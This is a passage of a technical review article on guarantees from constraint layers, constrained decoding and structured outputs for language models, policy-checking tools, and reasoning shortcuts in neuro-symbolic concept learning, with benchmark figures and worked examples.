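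Their aircraft test is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Across 45 collision-avoidance networks, accuracy stayed at 100% with the layer, while ART, a method that trains networks to be provably compliant, averaged about 94%. But the test treated the original networks' outputs as the correct answers, so those networks scored 100% by construction. One requirement permits only two of the five advisories in certain situations, and correcting a violation would change the top advisory. The networks violate this requirement on some inputs, but on none of the test inputs.

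The layer made far more corrections in a test on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, grouped into 20 families of five. The requirement was that a network's five top-ranked classes be the five members of one family. The base network violated this on about 98% of inputs, and the layer corrected every violation with no loss of accuracy.

Transparency protects only the top-ranked class. Suppose an image shows a dolphin, and the network ranks "shark" first and "dolphin" second. "Shark" belongs to the fish family and "dolphin" to the aquatic mammals, so the layer moves all five fish classes to the top, and "dolphin" drops to sixth place or lower. A system that uses only the top five classes would then miss the right answer.

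### When the requirement is false

If a requirement excludes the true answer, enforcing it guarantees an error on that input, whatever the network has learned. Renormalising gives the true output a probability of 0. Projection returns a point inside the permitted region, so the error is at least the distance from the truth to that region. If a requirement caps a quantity at 5 and the true value is 7, projection changes a correct prediction of 7 to 5, an error of 2. A layer that enforced "all ravens are black" would have to misstate either the colour or the species of a white raven.

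The accuracy gains reported earlier come from tasks where this could not happen, because every labelled answer satisfied the requirements.

The effect of a false requirement depends on how much probability the unconstrained model gives to the outputs that the requirement wrongly excludes. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026) proves this for sequence models by comparing the output distributions produced by enforcing the specified constraints and the true ones. The two distributions differ by the fraction of the larger permitted set's probability that lies outside the smaller set, where both sets are measured by their probability under the unconstrained model.

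Suppose a traffic light is amber, so the right output is neither red nor green, but someone has added the false rule that every light is red or green. If the base network gives "neither" a probability of 0.90, the rule moves that 0.90 to the outputs it allows. It would move only 0.01 for a worse network that gave "neither" a probability of 0.01. A false requirement therefore changes the probabilities most when the base network is most confident in the right answer.

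Training through the layer does not solve this. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) proves that if even one false hard rule excludes a case that really occurs, the standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one becomes infinite and the training signal vanishes. So the examples that contradict the rule can't teach the network that the rule is wrong.

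### Softening, abstaining and logging

Song and Hoehndorf address this by making uncertain rules soft. A soft rule multiplies the probability of a violating output by e^(−βλ) instead of 0, where λ is the weight of the rule and β sets the strength of all the rules together. For the amber light, suppose the base network gives "red" and "green" 0.05 each. With βλ = 1, "neither" has 77% of the probability after renormalising, so it is still the top answer. With βλ = 4 it has only 14%, and the top answer is wrong again. Song and Hoehndorf prove that if errors in the rules change each output's total penalty by at most ε, they change the logarithm of each output's probability by at most 2βε.

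A softened rule no longer guarantees that the output will satisfy it. In the first traffic-light example, a soft rule with βλ = 1 would lower the probability of the impossible output "red and green" from the base network's 50% to 27%. Song and Hoehndorf apply soft rules during training to concepts, the intermediate symbols from which a model works out its final answer. When they deleted rules at random, concept accuracy declined gradually. The main way to make the method fail was to add a deliberately chosen false rule, so they suggest learning how reliable each rule is.

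A system could also abstain whenever the base network's output violates a requirement. This would prevent the change from cat to dog, and a false requirement would result in no answer instead of a wrong one. But the CIFAR-100 network would have abstained on about 98% of images, and the driving networks on more than 90% of outputs. Leino and colleagues reject abstaining for unmanned aircraft, which cannot stop and wait for help in flight. Abstaining on every violation is practical only where violations are rare and someone else can make the decision.

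Logging records what the layer changed and keeps the guarantee. For a renormalising layer, it is useful to log Z, the total probability of the admissible outputs. In the cat example Z was 0.25, so the network put three quarters of its probability on outputs that the rules exclude. A low Z can come from a mistaken network or a false rule, and someone has to examine the input to find out which. *CAffNet* (2026), which presents another layer for linear requirements, recommends monitoring and independent validation in safety-critical uses, because its guarantee does not show that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate.

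Engineers could keep such a log short by recording only corrections that change the top class, though on the CIFAR-100 test this would have left the log empty. The log is more informative if the base network was trained without the layer. Training through a renormalising layer depends only on the relative probabilities of admissible outputs, so it doesn't train the network to keep the probability of inadmissible ones low. A low Z may then provide little information about either the input or the rule.

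## What does a guaranteed format say about a language model's answer?

A guaranteed format ensures that a program can read a language model's answer, but the answer can still be wrong. The guarantee usually comes from constrained decoding. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one. With constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted string. It masks the others by setting their probabilities to 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

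Developers usually define the permitted strings with a grammar or a schema, which lists the fields a document must contain and the type of value each one takes. Suppose a weather schema requires a unit, either "C" or "F", and a temperature, which can be any number. The mask limits the unit to tokens that begin one of the two permitted values, but it allows any number for the temperature, even an incorrect one.

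### What providers promise

OpenAI promises in its guide *Structured outputs* that a model "will always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". JSON is a common text format for exchanging data. In the company's own test on complex schemas, reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, a model with this feature complied 100% of the time, while the older gpt-4-0613 complied less than 40%.

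The guide also warns that outputs "can still contain mistakes", and that a model may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI requires developers to mark every field as required, so the model must fill each one, although a developer can allow "null". One example limits a temperature to between −130 and 130, which excludes 500 but permits 30 when the true figure is 20.

In another example, the Python code asks for the title and author names from "Attention Is All You Need", a well-known machine learning paper. The sample response under it fits the schema but describes a paper on interstellar navigation by a "Dr. Stella Voyager". The response was probably written for a different input.

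Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide promises schema compliance "in most cases" and lists the exceptions. The model may refuse the request, the response may reach its length limit before the document is complete, or a value may differ from the schema in capitalisation. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) also promises schema compliance.

These guarantees cover only the schemas that a provider accepts. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real software and tested six constrained decoding systems. The table shows the share of schemas that each system accepted and the share for which it produced a valid document, for simple function calls and for large schemas with 100 to 500 fields. Gemini is missing because it supported too few of the large schemas for its results to be reported.

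| System | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's system rejected most of the large schemas but complied with all those it accepted. The open-source systems accepted far more but often failed to produce compliant output, sometimes because they ran out of time and sometimes because they enforced a looser rule than the schema. In a separate test suite covering 45 features of the schema language, XGrammar permitted invalid documents for 38 features and Guidance for one. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and all these systems may have changed since early 2025.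 Still, the results show that the rule a system enforces can differ from the rule its user wrote.

### Masking one token at a time

Even when the system enforces exactly the right rule, masking can change which permitted answer the model favours. Suppose the only permitted strings are "ab" and "ba". The model starts with *a* with probability 0.6 and with *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, it writes *b* with probability 0.1. After *b*, it writes *a* with probability 0.9. Without masking, the model is more likely to write "ba" (0.36) than "ab" (0.06). Masking forces the second letter, so "ab" (0.6) becomes more likely than "ba" (0.4).

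| String | Model alone | With masking | Model's distribution, restricted to permitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| ba | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| bb | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Both letters can begin a permitted string, so the mask removes nothing at the first step and the model outputs *a* 60% of the time. After *a*, the mask forces *b*, however low its probability. Masking therefore makes "ab" the more common output, even though the model alone gives "ba" six times the probability of "ab".

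In general, masking gives a permitted string x the probability

p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ)

where p(x) is the model's own probability for the string and mₜ is the total probability it gives to permitted tokens at step t. For "ab" the divisor is 1 × 0.1, and for "ba" it is 1 × 0.9. Renormalising over whole outputs would instead divide both by the same total, 0.42, and preserve their ratio.

The distortion can grow with the length of the string. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that writes five-digit binary strings, all equally likely, under a grammar that permits only 0s after an initial 0. The grammar allows 17 strings, and only 00000 starts with 0. Masking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) says the problem arises because masking commits to the beginning of a string even when its most probable continuations are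 errors.

Masking, like renormalising, never makes a permitted correct answer less likely, but it can raise the probability of a wrong answer much more, as it does for "ab" if "ba" is correct. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000" but the format forbids commas, so it should write 89000. With the comma masked, the model might add another zero and write 890000, a valid number that is ten times too large.

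### Grammar-aligned decoding

To preserve the model's relative probabilities for permitted strings, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, if left unconstrained after that token, would produce a permitted string. In the two-letter example, *a* gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and *b* gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so "ab" would be produced 14% of the time. For a real grammar, the software would have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as "generally impractical".

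Grammar-aligned decoding, introduced by Park and colleagues, estimates these weights from samples. It starts by assuming that every permitted token will lead to a permitted string, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. Each sample then shows how much probability the mask removed. If the first sample is "ab", it shows that only 0.1 of the probability after *a* was permitted. The software lowers the weight of *a* to 0.06, and the chance of "ab" on the next attempt falls from 60% to 13%. Once it has also sampled "ba", the chance settles at 14%. Longer strings may need many samples. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026), the method converges to the model's distribution only as the number of samples grows without limit.

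*AdapTrack* (2025) also aims to preserve the relative probabilities of permitted strings. *GrammarRL* has a similar aim. It trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for complete outputs, so it can learn which early tokens lead to good results.

Aligned decoding preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, and these may favour a wrong answer. If "ab" is the correct answer, ordinary masking returns it 60% of the time, while a perfectly aligned method returns it only 14% of the time.

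### Programs that compile and programs that work

Code is a good test of what a format guarantee adds, because a compiler can check a program's form and tests can check what it does. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler and colleagues (2025) constrained six models writing TypeScript. The TypeScript compiler rejects programs that misuse types, for instance by passing text to a function that needs a number. Each time a model proposes a token, the researchers' software checks whether the program so far could still become well-typed. If not, it tries another token.

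The models wrote solutions to short problems from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP. On average, the constraint cut the number of programs with compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose by only 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the model and the collection.

One reason for the difference is that fewer than 9% of the 6,120 programs failed to compile without the constraint. Another is that most of the programs that compiled only with the constraint were still incorrect. The constraint reduced the number of compilation failures from 540 to 211, and the published pass rates imply that only about a third of those 329 additional programs passed their tests, including 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest model on HumanEval, and roughly 15 of 99 for Gemma 2 2B, the weakest. Passing tests is also weaker evidence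 of correctness than a machine-checked proof.

The software supported only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only where an unconstrained program had failed to compile. It therefore could not break a program that already worked. Biagiola and colleagues generated about 104,000 programs, half of them with the constraint applied throughout, and found that models usually passed more tests without it. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The share of its programs that compiled also fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some constrained runs reached their time or length limit before the program was complete.

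The main cause was that the constraint, which was meant to ensure that programs compile, also rejected valid ones. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, but 982 of them failed the constraint's check. In one case, the model called "isPalindrome" before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the constraint did not. The constraint blocked the rest of the name after "is", and the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that checks whether something is not a number. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers.

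Biagiola and colleagues then had three models write configuration files in TOML, a simple data format, under its complete grammar, which excludes no valid documents. In a further test, they also banned the space before each equals sign. The space is optional in TOML, so the ban does not limit what a model can express.

| Model | Valid files, free | Valid files, full grammar | Exact match, free | Exact match, full grammar | Exact match, space banned |
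|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.9% | 87.2% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.8% | 93.4% | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 91.7% | 91.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The full grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but barely helped the largest, because the largest rarely made syntax errors. Even with the full grammar, more than half of the valid files from Qwen2.5 32B did not match the intended content. Banning the space made the largest model exceed its time or length limit on 97% of attempts. A rule can therefore allow every correct answer in some form and still make the model much less likely to produce one.

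### Does a required format harm reasoning?

The evidence on whether required formats harm reasoning is mixed, partly because researchers have compared different things. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free prose with several degrees of format restriction and concluded that strict formats may hinder reasoning but can improve classification, where a fixed list of options prevents some errors. When a model first answered in prose and then converted its answer to the required format, accuracy was nearly the same as with prose alone. They tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku (listed in Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*), both long superseded.

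In a reply the same year, Will Kurt attributed the lower scores to poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues followed Kurt's prompts in their own test of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using three of the reasoning tasks. The model had to write a document with a field for its reasoning followed by a field for its answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.1% without masking and 81.6% to 83.8% with it, depending on the system. On combining the last letters of names, accuracy was 50.7% without masking and 51.2% to 54.0% with it. On tracking shuffled objects, one system made no difference and the others improved accuracy by 0.1 to 3.3 points.

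In Geng and colleagues' test, the unconstrained model appears to have received the same request for a structured document as the constrained model. The comparison therefore measures the effect of masking once a developer has chosen a format. It does not show whether the model would have done better in prose, so it does not refute the results of Tam and colleagues.

The order of the fields may also matter. A language model writes from left to right, so if the schema puts the answer before the reasoning, the model has to commit to an answer before it writes out any reasoning. OpenAI's system follows the order of fields in the schema, while Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones. In Anthropic's system, an optional reasoning field would therefore come after a required answer even if the developer listed the reasoning first.

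Newer models can reason before they begin the formatted answer, which removes one way a format could interfere with reasoning. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the model's direct output and leaves the preceding "thinking" text unconstrained, much as in Tam and colleagues' two-step method. The values in the final document can still be wrong, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures their accuracy separately from compliance with the schema. It cites another 2026 test, ExtractBench, in which leading models had to extract 12,867 fields from 35 PDF documents and had a per-field pass rate of 4.6%.

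### Checking answers against a company policy

Some tools check an answer's content as well as its format. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers one called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a model's answers with a company's written rules, such as those on employee benefits or mortgage approvals. In its 2024 preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, AWS advertised "a verifiable proof that a large language model (LLM) response is accurate".

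The product's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, describes a narrower guarantee. A customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into logical rules and a list of variables, such as an employee's length of service. The customer reviews and tests the result. When a chatbot answers, language models translate the conversation into values for those variables, and a logical procedure checks whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them.

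Only this last step is a proof. Suppose a policy grants parental leave after 12 months of service, and a chatbot tells an employee with nine months that they qualify. If the translation records 12 months instead of nine, the answer passes a logically correct check. The Sudoku solver that misreads a clue fails in the same way. AWS acknowledges that accuracy depends on the translation. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) adds that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined". A week earlier, AWS had advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). A correct proof introduces no errors, so the remaining ones presumably come from the translation or the policy.

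A "valid" result also covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The tool may return "valid" if the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. It ignores text unrelated to the policy, so it cannot detect that an answer is off-topic. AWS warns elsewhere that automated reasoning cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit subjective decisions that need human judgement.

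The tool reports its findings but, unlike constrained decoding, does not block anything. The customer's own software then determines whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

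## Do the model's symbols mean what the requirement assumes?

A requirement about "red light" constrains a symbol with that name, but doesn't ensure that the symbol corresponds to actual red lights. In the parental-leave example, a valid proof supported a wrong answer because a language model had put the wrong number into a variable. A driving system can fail in the same way. The rule "if there is a red light, stop" makes the car stop whenever the symbol "red light" is true, but a neural network sets that symbol and may have learned to respond to something other than red lights.

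In many neuro-symbolic models, a network predicts concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and fixed rules derive the final answer from them. Developers usually train these models on examples labelled with only the final answer, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Since training then checks only the final answer, the network can learn any meanings for the concepts that lead to the right answers.

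### Correct symbols and correct outputs

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, separate two kinds of correctness. Write s(x) for the symbols that the network predicts from input x, t(x) for the symbols that truly describe x, p for the program that applies the rules, and y(x) for the right answer. On input x, the model is

- symbol correct if s(x) = t(x)
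- output correct if p(s(x)) = y(x)

If the rules are right, a model with correct symbols has a correct output. The reverse doesn't follow, because the rules can turn different symbols into the same answer. Suppose a model adds two handwritten digits, 3 and 5, and its network reads both as 4. The total is still 8, which is correct, even though both symbols are wrong.

For some rules, a model can get every output right while misreading every symbol. Exclusive or (XOR) takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every handwritten 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still always gets the right result. Bembenek and Murray conclude that nobody can establish symbol correctness from outputs alone for rules like this one, whatever the training data, network design or accuracy. That requires some direct information about the symbols, such as earlier training on labelled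 digits.

A proof about the rules may not hold for the actual inputs if the network assigns them the wrong symbols. For example, the sum of two digits is provably at least as large as either digit. This also holds for the handwritten digits if the network reads them correctly. But if it reads a 9 and a 1 as 2 and 3, the output is 5, which satisfies the property for 2 and 3 but is smaller than the 9 on the page. Wrong symbols can also cause errors when the network is reused with different rules. The model that read 3 and 5 as two 4s returns 0 instead of −2 if subtraction replaces addition.

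### Reasoning shortcuts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a situation in which a model predicts labels accurately and in line with the rules but gives its concepts the wrong meanings. Training can reduce the errors of a network that occasionally misreads a digit, but it has nothing to correct in a reasoning shortcut because the wrong meanings produce the right answers.

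*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A network receives three images of digits, and training requires only that the digits it assigns to the first two add up to the digit it assigns to the third. The network can meet this requirement by labeling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

Showing the network every possible triple would not exclude the shortcut of reading every digit as 0. Suppose the network reads each image separately and reads the digit 1 as a. Then it must read 2 as a + a, 3 as 3a, and so on up to 9 as 9a. No reading can exceed 9, so a is either 1, which gives the intended meanings, or 0, which gives the shortcut. Both fit all the data.

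The usual version of digit addition removes the ambiguity by supplying the actual total. When both images show the digit d, the total is 2d, so a network that reads each image separately and consistently must read d as d. However, a network that looks at both images together can report the two digits in the wrong order without changing any total.

Even for separate readings, the guarantee is loose when training is imperfect. Marconato and colleagues report that, as the error on totals approaches zero, the error on digits is at most a constant times the k-th root of the error on totals, where k is the number of images added. With two images, a 1% error on totals allows an error on digits of up to 10% times that constant.

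The second example comes from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026). A network has to label four kinds of image, A, B, C and D, as 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The only constraints are that the labels of A and D add up to 3, those of B and C also add up to 3, and each label belongs to exactly one kind of image. A and D can take 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order, which makes four possibilities. B and C then take the remaining two labels in either order, so eight mappings satisfy every constraint, and only one of them is intended. If different kinds of image could share a label, there would be 16.

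### Symmetry, and why more data may not help

These alternatives come from symmetries, changes to the concepts that leave every answer the same. The sum of B and C doesn't depend on their order, so a network that has learned the intended labels and one that has swapped B and C fit the constraints equally well. Training can't favour the intended one, because the objective measures only fit.

Takemura and colleagues use this to derive a quick test. If swapping two labels turns one permitted mapping into another, the constraints do not determine the meanings. Constraints can pass this test and still not determine the meanings. Suppose three images should have the labels 0, 1 and 2, and the only constraints are that each label is one more than the label before it, with 2 followed by 0. Swapping any two labels breaks a constraint, but shifting all three gives 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, which both satisfy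 the constraints.

For a network flexible enough to learn any mapping, the number of shortcuts grows very quickly with the number of concept combinations that lead to the same answer. If M combinations do, the network can replace each of them with any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. Take a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian, a red light or both. Three combinations lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings always produce the right decision, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light before it can go, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of mappings rises to 7⁷, or 823,543.

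This calculation already assumes that the training data contains every combination of pedestrians and lights. A faulty model and a correct one make the same decision on each combination, so more images of the same combinations cannot distinguish the two models.

More data helps when the ambiguity comes from missing combinations. Marconato and colleagues describe a digit-addition task with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get both totals right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, and the first example then settles 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 settles 3, and the second example then settles 2.

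A less flexible network also has fewer shortcuts. For XOR, a network that processes both images together has 15 shortcuts. If it must process each image separately and in the same way, it has only one, which swaps 0 and 1. This restriction is practical for a row of digits but harder to apply to a street scene, where the system would first have to find the separate objects, and object detectors make errors.

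### Pedestrians as red lights

Marconato and colleagues describe this problem for BDD-OIA, a set of dashboard-camera images labelled with driving decisions. Under the simplified rule, the car stops for a pedestrian or a red light. A model that systematically mistakes pedestrians for red lights makes the same decisions as a correct model, but its explanations are misleading. When it stops for a pedestrian, it reports a red light that isn't there.

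The mistake becomes dangerous when developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the network predicts a red light and no pedestrian, the rules permit the ambulance to go. The ambulance then drives at the pedestrian, but the guarantee still holds because the decision satisfies every requirement given the predicted concepts.

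Formal verification of the ambulance could miss this. To prove that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians, engineers need a definition of "pedestrian" that software can apply to images. In neuro-symbolic verification, a trained network supplies that definition. If the network has learned a shortcut, the proof is about something other than pedestrians.

A shortcut doesn't harm a model's decisions if the model makes only the decisions it learned to make, in similar conditions. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error and must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before a door. The agent can confuse the two objects without losing any reward. The confusion matters only when a later task treats them differently.

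### How often do shortcuts appear?

Marconato and colleagues cite many benchmarks on which ordinary training produced shortcuts, but they consider it difficult to estimate how often this happens in real applications. Bembenek and Murray measured the gap between output and symbol accuracy. They trained models to add two handwritten digits, using 30,000 pairs labelled with their totals, and tested them on 5,000 more pairs. They compared three training methods that differ in how they guess the missing digit labels. One weighs all the digit pairs that fit the total, another takes the pair closest to the network's current reading, and the third picks pairs partly at random.

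Each method ran 100 times from different starting weights. Output accuracy exceeded symbol accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in six runs of the weighing method, seven of the closest-pair method and none of the random method. In another test, every training pair showed the same digit twice, and the methods started from a network that already read digits well. This time the random method produced such a gap in 10 of 100 runs, and the others never did. The random method still treated mismatched pairs as possible, so its guesses could replace correct readings with wrong ones.

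These failures were imperfect shortcuts. In the affected models, the network read some images of a digit as too high and others as too low by the same amount. The errors cancelled out in about half of the pairs, so about 50% of totals were right. The 30-point gap means that the network read both digits correctly in at most about 20% of pairs. An engineer would notice an accuracy of 50%, but a perfect shortcut would leave no such sign in the outputs.

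Takemura and colleagues instead counted the shortcuts a task permits, before any training. For eight tasks from the RSBench benchmark suite, they used a logic solver to search for mappings that satisfy the constraints, stopping at 10,000. The last column of the table shows how many concepts their repair procedure had to fix to the intended meaning, one at a time, to remove every shortcut.

| Task | Concepts to map | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each label has one use | Concepts fixed by repair |
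|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Not completed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Not completed |

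The arithmetic tasks needed only one or two fixed concepts. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix every concept, so the rules did almost nothing to determine what the concepts meant. Fixing every concept always leaves only the intended mapping, so the two repairs were incomplete because of the search procedure, not a limit of the tasks.

The counts for the visual-logic and driving tasks come from simplified versions with two to eight artificial examples each. The full training data would add constraints, which could only lower the counts. The counts don't show how often training would find a shortcut.

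The search took less than a second on every task, so developers can often run it before they collect data or choose a network. However, Takemura and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

### Adding information about the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the four-image example, two labels are enough. If A is labeled 0, D must be 3, and a label for B then settles the order of B and C. One label is not always enough, whichever image is labeled, because it has only four possible values and there are eight mappings to distinguish.

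This small number depends on the assumption that the network gives each kind of image a single fixed label. A more flexible network could learn the right concepts for the labelled combinations and wrong ones for the rest. Marconato and colleagues note that, in the worst case, developers would have to label every combination. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about 2.1 million combinations. Large pretrained models could reduce this work by supplying labels, but they can misidentify even basic visual concepts.

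Developers can also remove an ambiguity by adding a rule, but they have to notice it and find a true rule that does so. For example, the rule that red and green traffic lights never appear together helps to separate pedestrians from red lights. If an image shows a pedestrian and a green light, a network that labels the pedestrian as a red light breaks this rule, provided that it recognises the green light. Digit addition has no such rule to add, because the rules of arithmetic are already complete.

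Developers can also train one network on several tasks that share the same concepts. For the two examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, a developer could also have the network predict whether the first digit is greater than the second. This excludes the shortcut described earlier, but another remains possible: the network could read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

Marconato and colleagues instead recommend adding multiplication, and write that only the intended reading then fits both examples. But a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. The sum and product determine which two digits are present, and the comparison determines which is which, so training on all three tasks would remove every shortcut. Each task needs its own labels, and it is easy to overlook a remaining symmetry, as this example shows.

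A 2025 method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia, which Marconato and colleagues describe, uses prototypes to reduce the number of labels needed. Developers label a few examples of each concept. The network represents every image as a point in a feature space, and the average of a concept's labelled points becomes its prototype. The network then assigns concepts to new images by their distance from the prototypes. If the concepts form separate clusters in this space, one labelled example per concept reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labelling would. This condition is hard to meet in street scenes, where a pedestrian may be small, partly hidden or standing beside a traffic light.

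### Remedies without concept labels

Some methods change the training objective without requiring concept labels. One trains the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This prevents the network from classifying every digit as 0, because the concepts would not specify which digit to draw, but it still allows the network to swap 0 and 1, since it can learn to draw a 1 whenever it reports 0. Reconstruction also becomes difficult for real street images, which contain far more detail than the concepts record. Contrastive learning trains a network to give the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. It has a similar effect and is easier to train, but it has no formal guarantee.

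Takemura and Inoue published a logic-programming method in 2026 that also discourages merged concepts. It expresses logical rules as matrix operations, so that ordinary training can adjust them, and encourages each symbol to correspond to exactly one concept. In MNIST-Half, the network is given that 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, so it could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get both sums right. Requiring a different label for each digit rules this out. According to the counts in the table, this requirement alone leaves no shortcuts in MNIST-Half or MNIST-Math, but at least one in each of the other six tasks, including 10,000 or more in each driving task.

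A simpler idea is to leave the concepts as they are and rename them after training. This works if the network has only swapped them, consistently reporting pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, but not if the symbol "red light" responds to both, because renaming a symbol can't separate the things it responds to. Renaming also requires some labelled images to show which symbol corresponds to what.

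Even when there are too few concept labels for training, developers can use them to measure concept accuracy. Without labels, they can train several models to high accuracy on the task and compare the concepts each one learned. If the concepts differ, the task does not determine their meanings. Agreement is weaker evidence that it does, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

### Reporting doubt about concepts

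When a shortcut can't be removed, a model's confidence scores could at least reflect the uncertainty about what its concepts mean. Ordinary models tend to assign high confidence even to concepts they have learned wrongly. One proposed explanation is that many networks predict each concept independently of the others, given the image.

Suppose the images in an XOR task show 1 and 0. The intended reading is (1, 0), and the shortcut gives (0, 1). A model that represents the ambiguity should give each of these readings a probability of 50%, and it would lose no accuracy because both lead to the right answer. A model that predicts the bits independently can only represent the ambiguity by giving each bit a 50% chance of being 1. Each of the four possible readings then has a probability of 25%, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong answer. To keep its accuracy, the model has to assign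 all the probability to one reading. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for most sets of rules, independence prevents a model from representing this kind of ambiguity.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute a related claim by van Krieken and colleagues that assuming independence biases a model towards one of several permitted outputs. They represented a traffic light with two handwritten digits, where 1 means on and 0 means off. They trained two separate networks, one for each light, on 3,200 pairs of digits labelled only by whether they obeyed the rule against red and green together. The bias did not appear, and they attribute the earlier result to a shortened training objective that used only examples obeying the rule. They did find a similar bias in a single network that made no independence assumption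 and chose among all four combinations at once.

Their experiment does not refute the XOR argument, because only the intended meanings fit its training data. The pairs that break the rule have both lights on, so both symbols must be true there. When only red is on, the red network still outputs "on", so the green network must output "off". In XOR, two sets of meanings fit all the data, and the arithmetic above holds for any training objective.

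Shortcuts therefore come from the rules, the data and the flexibility of the network. Assuming independence does not cause them, but it can prevent a model from representing uncertainty about them. Marra and colleagues add that this assumption is a choice made in particular models, and that other neuro-symbolic models represent dependent concepts directly.

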